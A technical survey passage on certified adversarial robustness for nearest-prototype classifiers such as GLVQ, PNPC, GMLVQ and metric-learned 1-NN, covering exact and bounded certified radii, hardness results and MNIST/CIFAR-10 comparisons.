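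1. Find the closest right-class prototype $w^+$.
2. Compute the bound $\rho_{+j}$ for every wrong-class prototype, using the closed formula. Then recompute it with the pixel range, starting with the prototype that has the smallest value. Any prototype whose closed-formula bound already exceeds the best recomputed value needs no recomputation.
3. The smallest recomputed value is a certified radius. Stop here if a lower bound is sufficient.
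4. Apply the exactness test. If the tied point passes, the certified radius is exact, and no optimization is necessary.
5. Otherwise, solve the full problem for the wrong-class prototype that gave the smallest bound, with one constraint for each right-class prototype. Its solution is a successful attack, so its size $U$ is an upper bound on the exact radius.
6. Go through the other wrong-class prototypes. Skip any whose bound is at least $U$, solve the full problem for the rest, and lower $U$ whenever a solution is smaller. At the end, $U$ is the exact radius.

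The full problem is the quadratic program from 1-NN for the ℓ2 threat norm and a linear program for ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The pixel range adds only a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. The solver works on the dual and abandons a program as soon as its lower bound exceeds $U$.

Suppose the coordinates in the running example stay non-negative and there is a second wrong-class prototype at $(-5, 0)$. The closed formula gives 1.819 for $b$ and 2.35 for the new prototype. Accounting for the coordinate range raises the bound for $b$ to 1.875, which is still below 2.35, so the new prototype's bound needs no recomputation. The tied point $(1.875, 0)$ fails the exactness test because it is 2.125 from $b$ but only 2.004 from $a_2$. The quadratic program for $b$ then gives 1.903. This is also below 2.35, so the algorithm skips the new prototype and returns 1.903 after solving one program.

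### Training on the certified radius

PNPC's training chooses the prototypes that maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n} \min\left\{\, \min_j \max_i \rho_{ij}(z_r),\; R \,\right\},$$

the average certified radius of the $n$ training examples $z_r$, capped at $R$. Without the cap, training could push a few easy examples very far from the boundary at the expense of many others. With $R = 1.5$, for instance, the running example counts as 1.5 instead of 1.819, and training has no reason to improve it further.

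A misclassified example has an exact radius of zero by convention, and a constant zero would give training nothing to improve. Voráček and Hein therefore use a signed distance, which is negative on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose another training example, of the same class as $a_1$ and $a_2$, lies at $(3,0)$. It is 1 away from $b$ and more than 2 away from both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the classifier gets it wrong. The formula gives −1.091 for $a_1$ and −0.707 for $a_2$. The larger value, −0.707, enters the average, and its magnitude is the distance the example would have to move to receive the right label. The cap limits only positive values, so a mislabelled image deep inside another class can contribute a large negative value and keeps influencing the prototypes while it stays misclassified.

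If each certified radius is capped at $R$, the average equals the area under the curve of certified robust accuracy (CRA) against radius, from 0 to $R$. An example with certified radius 0.7 counts towards CRA at every radius below 0.7 and at none above. For the ten invented inputs in the introduction, with certified radii from 1.2 down to 0, a cap of 1 gives an area of 0.5. The objective uses signed distances, which lower its value for misclassified examples, so it is never larger than the area.

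Maximising $\min(\rho, R)$ is the same as minimising $\max(0, R - \rho)$, since the two add up to $R$. The second expression is nearly the triplet loss from LVQ, $2\max(0, \varepsilon - m)$. In effect, PNPC keeps the triplet loss and replaces the hypothesis margin with a better bound.

The contrast with GLVQ is greater. GLVQ commonly uses squared ℓ2 distances, and the negative of its loss is then

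$$\frac{(d^-)^2 - (d^+)^2}{(d^-)^2 + (d^+)^2}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{(d^-)^2 - (d^+)^2}{2\,\|w^- - w^+\|_2}$$

for PNPC's bound on the same two prototypes. The numerators are identical. GLVQ divides by a quantity that depends on how far the prototypes are from the input, whereas PNPC divides by the distance between the prototypes, which turns the numerator into a distance to the boundary.

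For example, suppose an input lies at 0 on a line. One classifier has its right-class prototype at 1 and its wrong-class prototype at 2, and another has them at 0 and 3. Both have their boundary at 1.5, so they give every point the same label, and PNPC's bound is 1.5 in both cases. GLVQ's ratio is 0.6 for the first classifier and 1 for the second, so GLVQ training would pull the right-class prototype onto the input even though no decision changes. This doesn't improve robustness, but it does keep prototypes close to the data. PNPC's objective doesn't directly reward a prototype for looking like a typical member of its class, which may matter to anyone who chose the method because people can look at its prototypes.

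### Does the new objective help?

Results for the published models suggest that training on the certified radius helps on MNIST. All values in the table are exact, so differences in certificate quality do not affect the comparison.

| Model on MNIST | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | Robust at ℓ2 radius 1.5 | at 1.58 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 400 | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
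| GLVQ | 256 | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |

However, PNPC also has more prototypes than GLVQ, so its advantage can't be attributed to the objective alone. On CIFAR-10 the advantage almost disappears, although PNPC has 800 prototypes per class and GLVQ only 128. PNPC's accuracy is 49.2% and GLVQ's is 48.6%. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, about 0.14, PNPC leads by 41.9% to 41.5%, but at radius 0.25 GLVQ leads by 37.9% to 36.4%. A better objective can't help much with photographs when the ℓ2 distance between two pictures has little to do with what they show.

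In a master's thesis from Mittweida, *Comparison of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization learning dynamic and numerical stability*, Boa (2023) compared the two approaches directly and concluded that the models of Saralajew and colleagues resist attacks better than PNPC. The experiments do not support this. On MNIST, Boa trained GLVQ for 1,000 passes through the data but PNPC for only 10. The ℓ∞ version of PNPC reached a CRA of only 10% to 28%, which suggests that it had barely learned the task. The ℓ2 version's accuracy under attack rose from 96.2% at radius 0.001 to 97.6% at radius 0.5, although a fixed classifier can't become more robust as the attacker's budget grows. The ℓ2 results at radius 0.3 also contradict the thesis's conclusion, since PNPC had a CRA of 93.4% while GLVQ's accuracy under attack was 82.8%. Boa suggests that the choice of training settings may explain the low scores.

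### Tightness and cost on MNIST

Voráček and Hein compared the ℓ2 certificates on the MNIST test set, using the PNPC with 4,000 prototypes.

| Certificate | Mean ℓ2 radius | Share of the exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 | 20% |
| Pairwise bound | 1.86 | 93% |
| Pairwise bound with pixel range | 1.96 | 98% |
| Exact radius | 1.99 | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the triangle inequality with the distance to a hyperplane. Taking the pixel range into account closes about three quarters of the remaining gap. The hypothesis margin does so badly here partly because of the training. As the example on the line shows, moving two prototypes closer together while their boundary stays in place shrinks the margin but does not change PNPC's objective.

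The next table gives the cost. A "program" is a quadratic program for ℓ2 and a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

| Threat norm | Lower bounds for the whole test set | Correctly classified images that pass the exactness test | Programs per remaining image | Exact radius, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 188 s | 43.8% | 1.86 | 0.54 s |
| ℓ2 | 33 s | 32.6% | 1.77 | 0.49 s |
| ℓ∞ | 131 s | 21.3% | 2.75 | 1.3 s |

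In the worst case, an image needs 3,600 programs, one for each wrong-class prototype. For ℓ2, the entire test set needed only 11,630, so screening removed nearly all the programs. Computing exact ℓ2 radii for the test set takes roughly an hour, about a hundred times as long as computing the lower bounds. This is acceptable for a final evaluation but far too slow for training, which requires new bounds after every update. Training with the lower bounds takes a few hours on a laptop.

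The exactness test succeeded more often for the GLVQ model on CIFAR-10, for 72% to 76% of correctly classified images, depending on the threat norm. That model has only 1,280 prototypes, so fewer right-class prototypes could interfere at the tied point. Computing its exact ℓ2 radii took 0.25 seconds per image.

A small gap in the mean radius can still noticeably change the share of images certified at a particular radius, because many images may have certified radii just above it. A faster version of the pairwise certificate takes less than two seconds for the MNIST test set and certifies 67% of the images at radius 1.58, whereas the exact computation certifies 73.0%.

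### Certifying the GLVQ models again

The exact method works for any nearest-prototype classifier that uses ℓ2 as its decision distance, regardless of how it was trained. Voráček and Hein applied it to the GLVQ models from 2020 without changing the prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues reported the values in the first two columns of percentages below.

| ℓ2 GLVQ model | Threat norm, radius | CRA from hypothesis margin | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
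|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 34.4% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.9% | 81.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 38.1% | 41.6% | 41.5% |

The 2020 attacks were within a percentage point of the exact values in all three cases, so the certificates account for almost all of each gap. At ℓ2 radius 1.58 on MNIST, the certificates failed to prove stability for nearly half of the stable images. The ℓ∞ result is more extreme because the older figure also depended on dividing by 28. On CIFAR-10 the radius is so small that even the hypothesis margin exceeds it for most stable images.

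A loose certificate also distorts comparisons between models. The published CRA at radius 1.58 was 34.4% for GLVQ and is 73.0% for PNPC, a difference of 38.6 percentage points. Computing GLVQ's radii exactly accounts for 32.7 of those points, and the new prototypes account for 5.9. Attributing the whole difference to training would overstate its contribution by a factor of more than six.

The hypothesis margin would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. PNPC's mean margin is 0.39, and no margin counts as less than zero, so at most a quarter of the test images can have a margin of 1.58 or more. PNPC's CRA under this certificate would therefore be at most 25%, below GLVQ's 34.4%, although PNPC is the more robust model.

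## Prototypes under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances: which certificates can be computed

The exact method for ℓ2 prototypes works because the boundary between any two of them is flat. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, the boundary bends. For some combinations of decision distance and threat norm, a certificate can still be computed efficiently, but for others even finding the distance to the boundary between two prototypes is NP-hard.

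### The shape of the boundary

The bisector of two prototypes is the set of points equally far from both. For $a_1 = (0,1)$ and $b = (4,0)$ from the running example, the ℓ2 bisector is the line $4x_1 - x_2 = 7.5$. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bisectors each consist of three straight pieces.

| Decision distance | Lower piece | Middle piece | Upper piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ray straight down from (1.5, 0) | segment from (1.5, 0) to (2.5, 1) | ray straight up from (2.5, 1) |
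| ℓ∞ | diagonal ray from (2, −1), down and to the left | segment from (2, −1) to (2, 2) | diagonal ray from (2, 2), up and to the right |

The ℓ1 bisector between two prototypes bends where one of its coordinates equals the same coordinate of either prototype. The ℓ∞ bisector bends where the coordinate that differs most from a prototype changes.

*Polyhedral combinatorics of bisectors* (Jal and Jochemko, 2023) counts the flat pieces for prototypes in general position with $d$ coordinates. Under ℓ∞ there are $d^2 - d + 1$ pieces, which is 613,873 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Under ℓ1 there are at least $2^{d-2}$, too many for a program to examine one by one.

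For some special positions of the prototypes, the bisector includes whole regions. Under ℓ1, every point with $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 \ge 0$ is equally far from $a_2 = (2,-2)$ and $b$. The input $z = (0,0)$ is one of these points, at distance 4 from each prototype. Under ℓ∞, such regions appear whenever two prototypes share a coordinate.

### Which radii are hard to compute

Voráček and Hein determined the computational complexity of the pairwise bound and the exact radius for every combination of the three norms. In the table, "d" means that the running time is proportional to the number of coordinates, and "d log d" includes the time to sort them. The pairwise column applies to any input, while the exact-radius column assumes that coordinates lie between 0 and 1.

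| Decision distance | Threat norm | Pairwise bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | d | polynomial |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | d log d | polynomial |
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | d | NP-hard |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | d log d | NP-hard |

With ℓ2 prototypes, all the certificates can be computed in polynomial time, because each prototype of the right class adds one linear constraint. With ℓ1 prototypes, the difficulty depends on the threat norm. With ℓ∞ prototypes, the threat norm hardly matters, because comparing two prototypes is always easy and handling many at once is always hard. The number of flat pieces in the bisectors doesn't fully explain these differences, since ℓ1 prototypes are easy to certify against ℓ∞ changes even though their bisectors have exponentially many pieces.

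### The pairwise formula for ℓ∞ prototypes and ℓ∞ changes

Let $w_i$ be a right-class prototype, $w_j$ a wrong-class prototype, and $s_l$ the sign of $w_j - w_i$ in coordinate $l$. The worst change of size ε moves each coordinate $l$ by ε in the direction $s_l$, from $w_i$ towards $w_j$.

1. Suppose an attack has already succeeded, so the input is at least as close to $w_j$ as to $w_i$. Moving one more coordinate in the direction $s_l$ can't undo this. If the move overshoots $w_j$, the input is still farther from $w_i$ in that coordinate.
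2. The move might instead bring the input closer to $w_i$ in that coordinate. The input was then on the far side of $w_i$ and so even farther from $w_j$. In a successful attack, a coordinate like this can't be the one with the largest difference from $w_i$, so the distance to $w_i$ doesn't fall.
3. The attacker may therefore use the full budget in every coordinate. Let $A$ be the largest value of $s_l(w_{j,l} - z_l)$, the longest way still to go to $w_j$. Let $B$ be the largest value of $s_l(z_l - w_{i,l})$, the farthest the input is already past $w_i$. The attack succeeds as soon as $B + \varepsilon$ reaches $A - \varepsilon$.

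This gives

$$\rho_{ij} = \tfrac12\left[\max_l\, s_l\,(w_{j,l} - z_l) \;-\; \max_l\, s_l\,(z_l - w_{i,l})\right].$$

For $a_1$ and $b$, the signs are $(1, -1)$, so $A = \max(4, 0) = 4$, $B = \max(0, 1) = 1$, and the bound is 1.5. For $a_2$ and $b$, the signs are $(1, 1)$, $B$ is 2, and the bound is 1.

Both values equal half the difference of the distances. In general, $A$ is the distance to $w_j$ for any input that is closer to $w_i$, while $B$ can be smaller than the distance to $w_i$. When it is smaller, the formula improves on the hypothesis margin. This happens when the right-class prototype lies between the input and the wrong-class prototype. With $w_i = (2,0)$ and $w_j = (4,1)$, the input $(0,0)$ has a hypothesis margin of 1 but a pairwise bound of 2.

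The formula as printed assumes that the prototypes differ in every coordinate. Let $w_i = (0,0)$, $w_j = (4,0)$ and $z = (0,3)$. Since the sign of zero is zero, the formula leaves out the second coordinate and returns 2. But adding 0.5 to both coordinates of $z$ gives $(0.5, 3.5)$, which is 3.5 from both prototypes. If a tie counts as a successful attack, $B$ must also cover the absolute difference $|z_l - w_{i,l}|$ in each shared coordinate, and the bound falls to 0.5.

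One can remove such ties by shifting the points slightly, as *On the Computational Complexity of Linear Discrepancy* (2020) does for ℓ∞ Voronoi diagrams. For a classifier, the direction of the shift affects the bound. Moving $w_j$ to $(4, 0.001)$ leaves the bound at 0.5, while moving it to $(4, -0.001)$ raises the bound to 2.

Against ℓ1 changes, an attacker can put the whole budget on a single coordinate. The attacker moves the budget spent on other coordinates to the one with the largest difference from $w_i$ and uses it to increase that difference. The distance to $w_i$ grows by the full amount moved, and the distance to $w_j$ grows by no more than that. A program therefore only has to try each coordinate in turn. Single-coordinate changes also expose a weakness of ℓ∞ prototypes on images. If all prototypes stay within the pixel range and are black in one corner, turning that corner pixel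 white puts the image at distance 1 from every prototype.

### Many right-class prototypes under ℓ∞

The certificate for the running example is $\max(1.5, 1) = 1.5$, but the exact radius is 2. The bound from $a_1$ corresponds to an attack that lowers the second coordinate, but this brings the input close to $a_2$, and moving away from $a_2$ requires raising that coordinate. The nearest point on the decision boundary is $(2,0)$, which is at distance 2 from all three prototypes.

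Under ℓ∞, an input is at least $r$ away from a prototype if it differs from it by at least $r in any one coordinate. The attacker has to choose such a coordinate for each correct-class prototype, and these choices can conflict, which makes the exact radius NP-hard to compute.

Voráček and Hein use this to encode 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The encoding has one coordinate per variable, plus one extra coordinate. In the variable coordinates, 1 means true and 0 means false.

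- The wrong-class prototype is 0 everywhere except for a 3 in the extra coordinate. Since inputs can't exceed 1, they are always at least 2 away from it.
- Each clause becomes a right-class prototype, with −1 for a plain variable, 2 for a negated one and 0 elsewhere. "A or B or not C" becomes $(-1, -1, 2, 0)$. No input is more than 2 away from it.

The label can therefore change only at an input exactly 2 away from every right-class prototype. The input $(0,0,0,1)$ makes C false, which satisfies the clause, so it is 2 away from $(-1,-1,2,0)$. The input $(0,0,1,1)$ violates the clause and is only 1 away. Finding any input where the label can change means solving the formula, so the problem is hard whichever norm measures the change to the input.

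The construction needs prototypes outside the pixel range. Learned prototypes can lie there, but stored images can't, so this proof does not cover 1-NN on images.

### Two prototypes under ℓ1

An ℓ1 distance is a sum over coordinates, so we can examine separately how each coordinate contributes to the right-class prototype's lead, the distance to $w_j$ minus the distance to $w_i$. Suppose $w_i$ lies between the input and $w_j$ in some coordinate. As the input moves towards $w_i$ in that coordinate, both distances shrink equally, so the attacker uses up part of the allowed perturbation without reducing the lead. Between $w_i$ and $w_j$ the lead falls by 2 for every unit of movement, and beyond $w_j$ it stays constant again.

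This has the same structure as the knapsack problem, which is to pick the items with the highest total value under a weight limit. For example, suppose the items have weights 3, 4 and 5 and values 4, 5 and 6, and the question is whether a total value of 9 is possible with a weight limit of 7. The input is 0 in every coordinate. In the coordinate for each item, the wrong-class prototype is at the item's weight, and the right-class prototype is closer to the input by a hundredth of the item's value.

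| Coordinate | Right-class prototype | Wrong-class prototype | Cost of reaching the wrong-class prototype | Reduction of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2.96 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Item 2 | 3.95 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Item 3 | 4.94 | 5 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Extra | 7 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 0.06 |

The lead starts at 0.18. The extra coordinate only sets this target, and approaching it would use the whole budget for no gain. With an ℓ1 budget of 7, the attacker can remove the lead only by moving the coordinates of items 1 and 2, and these two items are also the solution of the knapsack problem. Knapsack is NP-hard in general, so computing the pairwise bound is too. The same proof works for ℓ2 changes, with the prototypes placed near the square roots of the weights.

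Under an ℓ∞ threat norm, changing one coordinate does not limit how much the others can change. The attacker moves each coordinate by ε towards its value in the wrong-class prototype, or exactly to that value if it is less than ε away. This is the best move against every right-class prototype at once, so the certificate $\min_j \max_i \rho_{ij}$ is exact. With ℓ1 distances in the running example, the exact ℓ∞ radius is 1.5, and $(1.5, 0)$ is at distance 2.5 from all three prototypes.

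### What hardness means for real data

Barceló and colleagues prove that under ℓ1 it is NP-complete to decide whether a k-NN classifier changes its label within a given distance, even when every feature is 0 or 1. This hardness result concerns only the worst case, and they found explanations for 1-NN in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, using solvers for integer programming and logical formulas. In one example from black-and-white MNIST images, the smallest change that turns a 4 into a 9 alters 13 of 784 pixels.

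Hardness doesn't rule out good lower bounds either. For ℓ1 prototypes and ℓ1 changes, one can let the attacker take a fraction of an item, using only the same fraction of the change it requires. A program can solve this easier problem by sorting the coordinates by their reduction per unit of change. This relaxation can only help the attacker, so the result is a certified radius. For an input at 0 on a line with prototypes at 1 and 2, the certified radius is 1, compared with a margin of 0.5 and an exact radius of 1.5. It is unclear how well this would work on images, and Voráček and Hein's experiments include no ℓ1 prototypes.

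A classifier whose certificate is hard to compute can still be easy to attack, because an attacker needs to find only one change within the budget that alters the prediction, while a certificate has to rule out all such changes.

### How tight the ℓ∞ certificates are on MNIST

Voráček and Hein trained an ℓ∞ version of PNPC on its pairwise bound and compared it with the ℓ∞ GLVQ model from 2020. They computed the upper bounds with AutoAttack, using the negative distance to each class's closest prototype as the class score.

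| ℓ∞ model | Accuracy | CRA / URA at 0.1 | CRA / URA at 0.3 | CRA / URA at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 94.69% | 91.19% / 91.19% | 78.68% / 78.86% | 65.58% / 65.96% |
| GLVQ | 96.34% | 93.52% / 93.52% | 80.76% / 81.04% | 61.29% / 62.94% |

It is unknown whether PNPC is robust on only 18 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and on 38 at radius 0.4. Computing the exact radius may be NP-hard, but at these radii an exact method would settle only those few remaining images. The GLVQ model leaves 165 images undecided at radius 0.4.

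In 2020 the gap between GLVQ's certified accuracy and the upper bound from attacks was 4.2 percentage points at radius 0.3. The better certificate raised the certified accuracy by about 1.4 points, and the stronger attack lowered the upper bound by about 2.6. Under ℓ2, by contrast, the loose certificate had caused almost the whole gap.

Training on the certificate also helps less than under ℓ2. PNPC outperforms GLVQ only at radius 0.4, and GLVQ is more accurate and more robust at the smaller radii. Both fall well short of the best certified neural networks, which reach about 93% at radius 0.3. One likely reason for the small benefit is that the pairwise bound hardly differs from the hypothesis margin. For PNPC, the mean margin is 0.3545, the mean pairwise bound is 0.3560, and the mean bound with the pixel range is 0.3616.

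Accounting for the pixel range can make the bound exact. If coordinates in the running example can't be negative, the attacker can no longer lower the second coordinate to move away from $a_1$, and the certificate rises from 1.5 to the exact radius, 2.

The margin is so tight because an ℓ∞ attacker can usually increase the distance to the right-class prototype and reduce the distance to the other, each by the full size of the perturbation, as in the running example. The margin is loose only if approaching the other prototype would require every pixel with a large difference from the right-class prototype to reduce that difference. With hundreds of pixels, there is usually one that can increase it instead.

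An ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between pixels, and differences irrelevant to the choice between two prototypes increase both distances. Suppose two prototypes differ by 1 in one coordinate and agree in 100 others. The input matches the right-class prototype in the first coordinate and is 0.3 away from both prototypes in each of the rest. Its ℓ2 distances are 3 and 3.16, so the margin is 0.08, although the boundary is 0.5 away. Its ℓ∞ distances are 0.3 and 1, so the margin is 0.35. This margin is exact if ties count as successful attacks, because an attacker can make the input 0.65 away from both prototypes. To do so, the attacker moves the first coordinate 0.35 towards the wrong-class prototype and one other coordinate 0.35 further from the prototypes' shared value.

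## Prototypes behind a learned map, linear or deep

Classifiers that compare prototypes with photographs pixel by pixel are not very accurate, as the CIFAR-10 results showed. The usual remedy is to transform the input before measuring distances. The transformation may be a matrix that weights some features more than others, or a deep neural network whose output, the embedding, is a shorter list of learned features.

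The certificates for prototypes remain valid after the map, but they cover changes to the embedding, while an attacker changes the input. If a map multiplies every coordinate by 1,000, a certified radius of 5 after the map protects the input only against changes smaller than 0.005. A deep network may stretch some directions by a large and unknown factor, and without a bound on that factor, a radius in the embedding gives no guarantee for the input. The embedding radius is enough when the threat is also defined after the map, as when a fixed perceptual embedding is used to measure how much an image has changed.

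### The composition rule

Let φ be the map and $L$ its Lipschitz constant, so that

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(z)\| \le L\,\|x - z\|$$

for any two inputs. Suppose that moving the embedding of $z$ by less than $r$ cannot change the label. A change to the input smaller than $r/L$ moves the embedding by less than $L \cdot r/L = r$, so the label stands. The certified radius for the input is therefore $r/L$.

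*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) states this as a theorem and calls it "somewhat trivial". The proof uses the inequality only for $z$ and points within $r/L$ of it, so a bound on the stretching near the input is enough. The two norms may also differ, as long as $L$ relates one to the other.

With the hypothesis margin $m$ as the radius after the map, the rule gives $m/L$. This is also the standard certificate for neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, explains that the lead of the highest class score over the second highest, rescaled by $L$, is a certified radius that takes one run of the network to compute. A nearest-prototype classifier can also score each class, using the negative distance to its closest prototype. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified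 Robustness* (2022) proves for 1-NN under ℓ∞ that these scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. When the distances are measured after the map, each score changes by at most $L$ per unit of input change, so the lead of one over another changes by at most $2L$.

For example, suppose the map multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. The input is $(0,0)$, the right-class prototype is $(1,0)$ and the wrong-class prototype is $(0,1)$. The map moves the wrong-class prototype to $(0,10)$, so the distances are 1 and 10 and the margin is 4.5. The map's Lipschitz constant is 10, so the certified radius is 0.45.

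The rule can be very loose, because $L$ measures only how much the map stretches the direction it stretches most. If the wrong-class prototype is at $(4,0)$ instead, all three points lie on the first axis, which the map leaves unchanged. The boundary is then 2.5 from the input, but the margin is 1.5, so the rule certifies only 0.15.

### The exact formula for a matrix metric

We can avoid this loss when the map is linear. Let $Q$ be its matrix and $\|Q(x-w)\|_2$ the decision distance. The square of this distance is $(x-w)^{\mathsf T}M(x-w)$ with $M = Q^{\mathsf T}Q$, called a Mahalanobis distance. As with the plain ℓ2 distance, the quadratic term cancels when we compare two prototypes, so the boundary between them is flat.

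Let $D_i$ and $D_j$ be the distances after the map from the input $z$ to a right-class prototype $w_i$ and a wrong-class prototype $w_j$. A change δ brings the input at least as close to $w_j$ as to $w_i$ exactly when

$$\langle M(w_j - w_i),\ \delta\rangle \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(D_j^2 - D_i^2\right).$$

By Hölder's inequality, the smallest such change in threat norm $q$ has size

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{D_j^2 - D_i^2}{2\,\|M(w_j - w_i)\|_{q^*}}$$

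if $z$ is closer to $w_i$. In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang and colleagues derive this formula for ℓ2. If $M$ is the identity matrix, it is the pairwise bound for plain ℓ2 prototypes.

In the example, $M$ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so $M(w_j - w_i) = (-1, 100)$, which has length 100.005. The numerator is $100 - 1 = 99$, and the exact ℓ2 radius is $99/200.01 \approx 0.495$. Most of the difference from 0.45 comes from using the margin, because the pairwise bound after the map is 4.93, and dividing it by 10 gives 0.493. With the wrong-class prototype at $(4,0)$, however, the matrix formula gives the correct 2.5, while the pairwise bound divided by 10 gives only 0.25.

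Under ℓ2, the matrix formula always gives a value at least as large as the composition rule's, because $\|Q^{\mathsf T}Qv\|$ is at most $L\,\|Qv\|$ for every vector $v$. The matrix formula accounts for how much the matrix stretches the direction between the two prototypes, while the composition rule uses the worst-case stretch for every direction.

The other ℓ2 methods, including the certificate for many prototypes and the quadratic programs for the exact radius of 1-NN, also work with the new constraints.

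### Why GMLVQ is easy to attack

Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns the matrix $Q$ together with the prototypes by minimising the GLVQ loss. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) compared GMLVQ with GLVQ and the tangent variant GTLVQ on MNIST in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They chose prototype numbers that gave each of the larger models about a million parameters. They also tested an ordinary convolutional network and one that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3.

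The study ran nine attacks against each model on all 10,000 test images. For each image and norm, it recorded the smallest change that fooled the model in any attack. The table shows how many images each model still classified correctly when changes were limited to a fixed size.

| Model | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 12 changed pixels | Median ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
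| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% | 1.5 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% | 2.1 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% | 2.1 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% | 2.2 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0.5 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary network | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% | 1.5 |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% | 1.5 |

With one prototype per class, GMLVQ is more accurate than GLVQ but has almost no robustness. A stronger attack could still lower the figures for the other models. GLVQ's ℓ2 figure is probably close to exact, though, because Voráček and Hein later computed an exact value of 69.7% at the same radius for a similar model. Neither GLVQ nor GTLVQ is robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, and both models in this study classify by ℓ2 distance.

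Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a large margin makes a classifier robust only if the margin is measured in the space where the attack takes place. They also suspect that GMLVQ collapses dimensions, meaning that its matrix uses only a few directions. This can help accuracy, for instance by discarding a feature that varies widely within a class.

A learned map can bring the decision boundary closer to an input. Suppose the input and the right-class prototype are both at $(0,0)$ and the wrong-class prototype is at $(4, 0.2)$. Under the plain ℓ2 distance, the boundary is 2.0 away. A matrix that ignores the first coordinate reduces this to 0.1, because the attacker now only has to raise the second coordinate past the midpoint. If the matrix also multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the margin after the map rises from 0.1 to 1, but the boundary in the input space is still 0.1 away.

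In the experiment, Saralajew and colleagues rescaled the matrix after every training step so that the squares of its entries added up to 1. Such a matrix has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it cannot lengthen any change to the input, and a margin measured after the map is a valid certificate for the input without further scaling. But the GLVQ loss depends on the ratio of two distances, so training on it does not keep margins large in absolute terms. If the matrix shrinks the distances between digits much more than it shrinks an attacker's change, very little margin remains.

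GTLVQ avoids this because its map is more restricted. For each prototype, it removes a few directions of variation (12 in this study) and keeps all the others at full length. Saralajew and colleagues also considered discouraging GMLVQ from collapsing dimensions with a known penalty that spreads the matrix's weight evenly over all directions, but its computation can be numerically unstable, and they could not train such a model on MNIST.

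### Training a metric on its certificate

Wang and colleagues' adversarially robust metric learning (ARML) keeps all training examples as prototypes and trains only the matrix $M$, directly on the pairwise bound $\rho_{ij}$. At each step it takes a training example, randomly picks one of its ten nearest neighbours from its own class and one of its ten nearest from other classes, and changes the matrix to increase $\rho_{ij}$ for that pair. The example itself doesn't count as a neighbour, since its distance of zero would make every label look correct. Unlike the margin, $\rho_{ij}$ can't grow through rescaling alone, because doubling $Q$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four.

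The paper compares ARML with the plain ℓ2 distance and with established methods that learn a metric for accuracy. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) maximises a smooth version of 1-NN accuracy on the training set. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) keeps neighbours of the same class close and pushes other classes away by a margin. The table gives exact robust accuracy for 1-NN on 1,000 MNIST test images, calculated as 100% minus the paper's error rate.

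| Metric | Accuracy | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ℓ2 | 96.7% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 47.9% | 21.2% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 86.0% | 54.8% | 16.1% | 2.3% |
| LMNN | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 54.5% | 24.3% |

LMNN has the same problem as GMLVQ. It creates large margins after the map, but its robust accuracy at radius 1 is close to zero. ARML is slightly more accurate than NCA and more robust than the plain distance at every radius, so it gains robustness on MNIST without losing accuracy.

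Among the six datasets, the gains over the plain distance are largest on Splice, a two-class problem with 60 features where the plain distance does badly. ARML raises accuracy there from 68.0% to 87.0% and robust accuracy at radius 0.1 from 48.7% to 76.7%. On Pendigits, which has 16 features, robust accuracy improves by less than one percentage point at every radius. For k-NN with k = 11 on MNIST, certified robust accuracy at radius 1.5 rises from 38.2% to 46.3%, and accuracy under attack rises from 84.5% to 89.1%.

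ARML trains quickly. On USPS, a set of 256-pixel digits, 100 iterations took 146 seconds on a CPU, compared with 481 seconds for NCA and 66 for LMNN. On a GPU, ARML training took 11 seconds.

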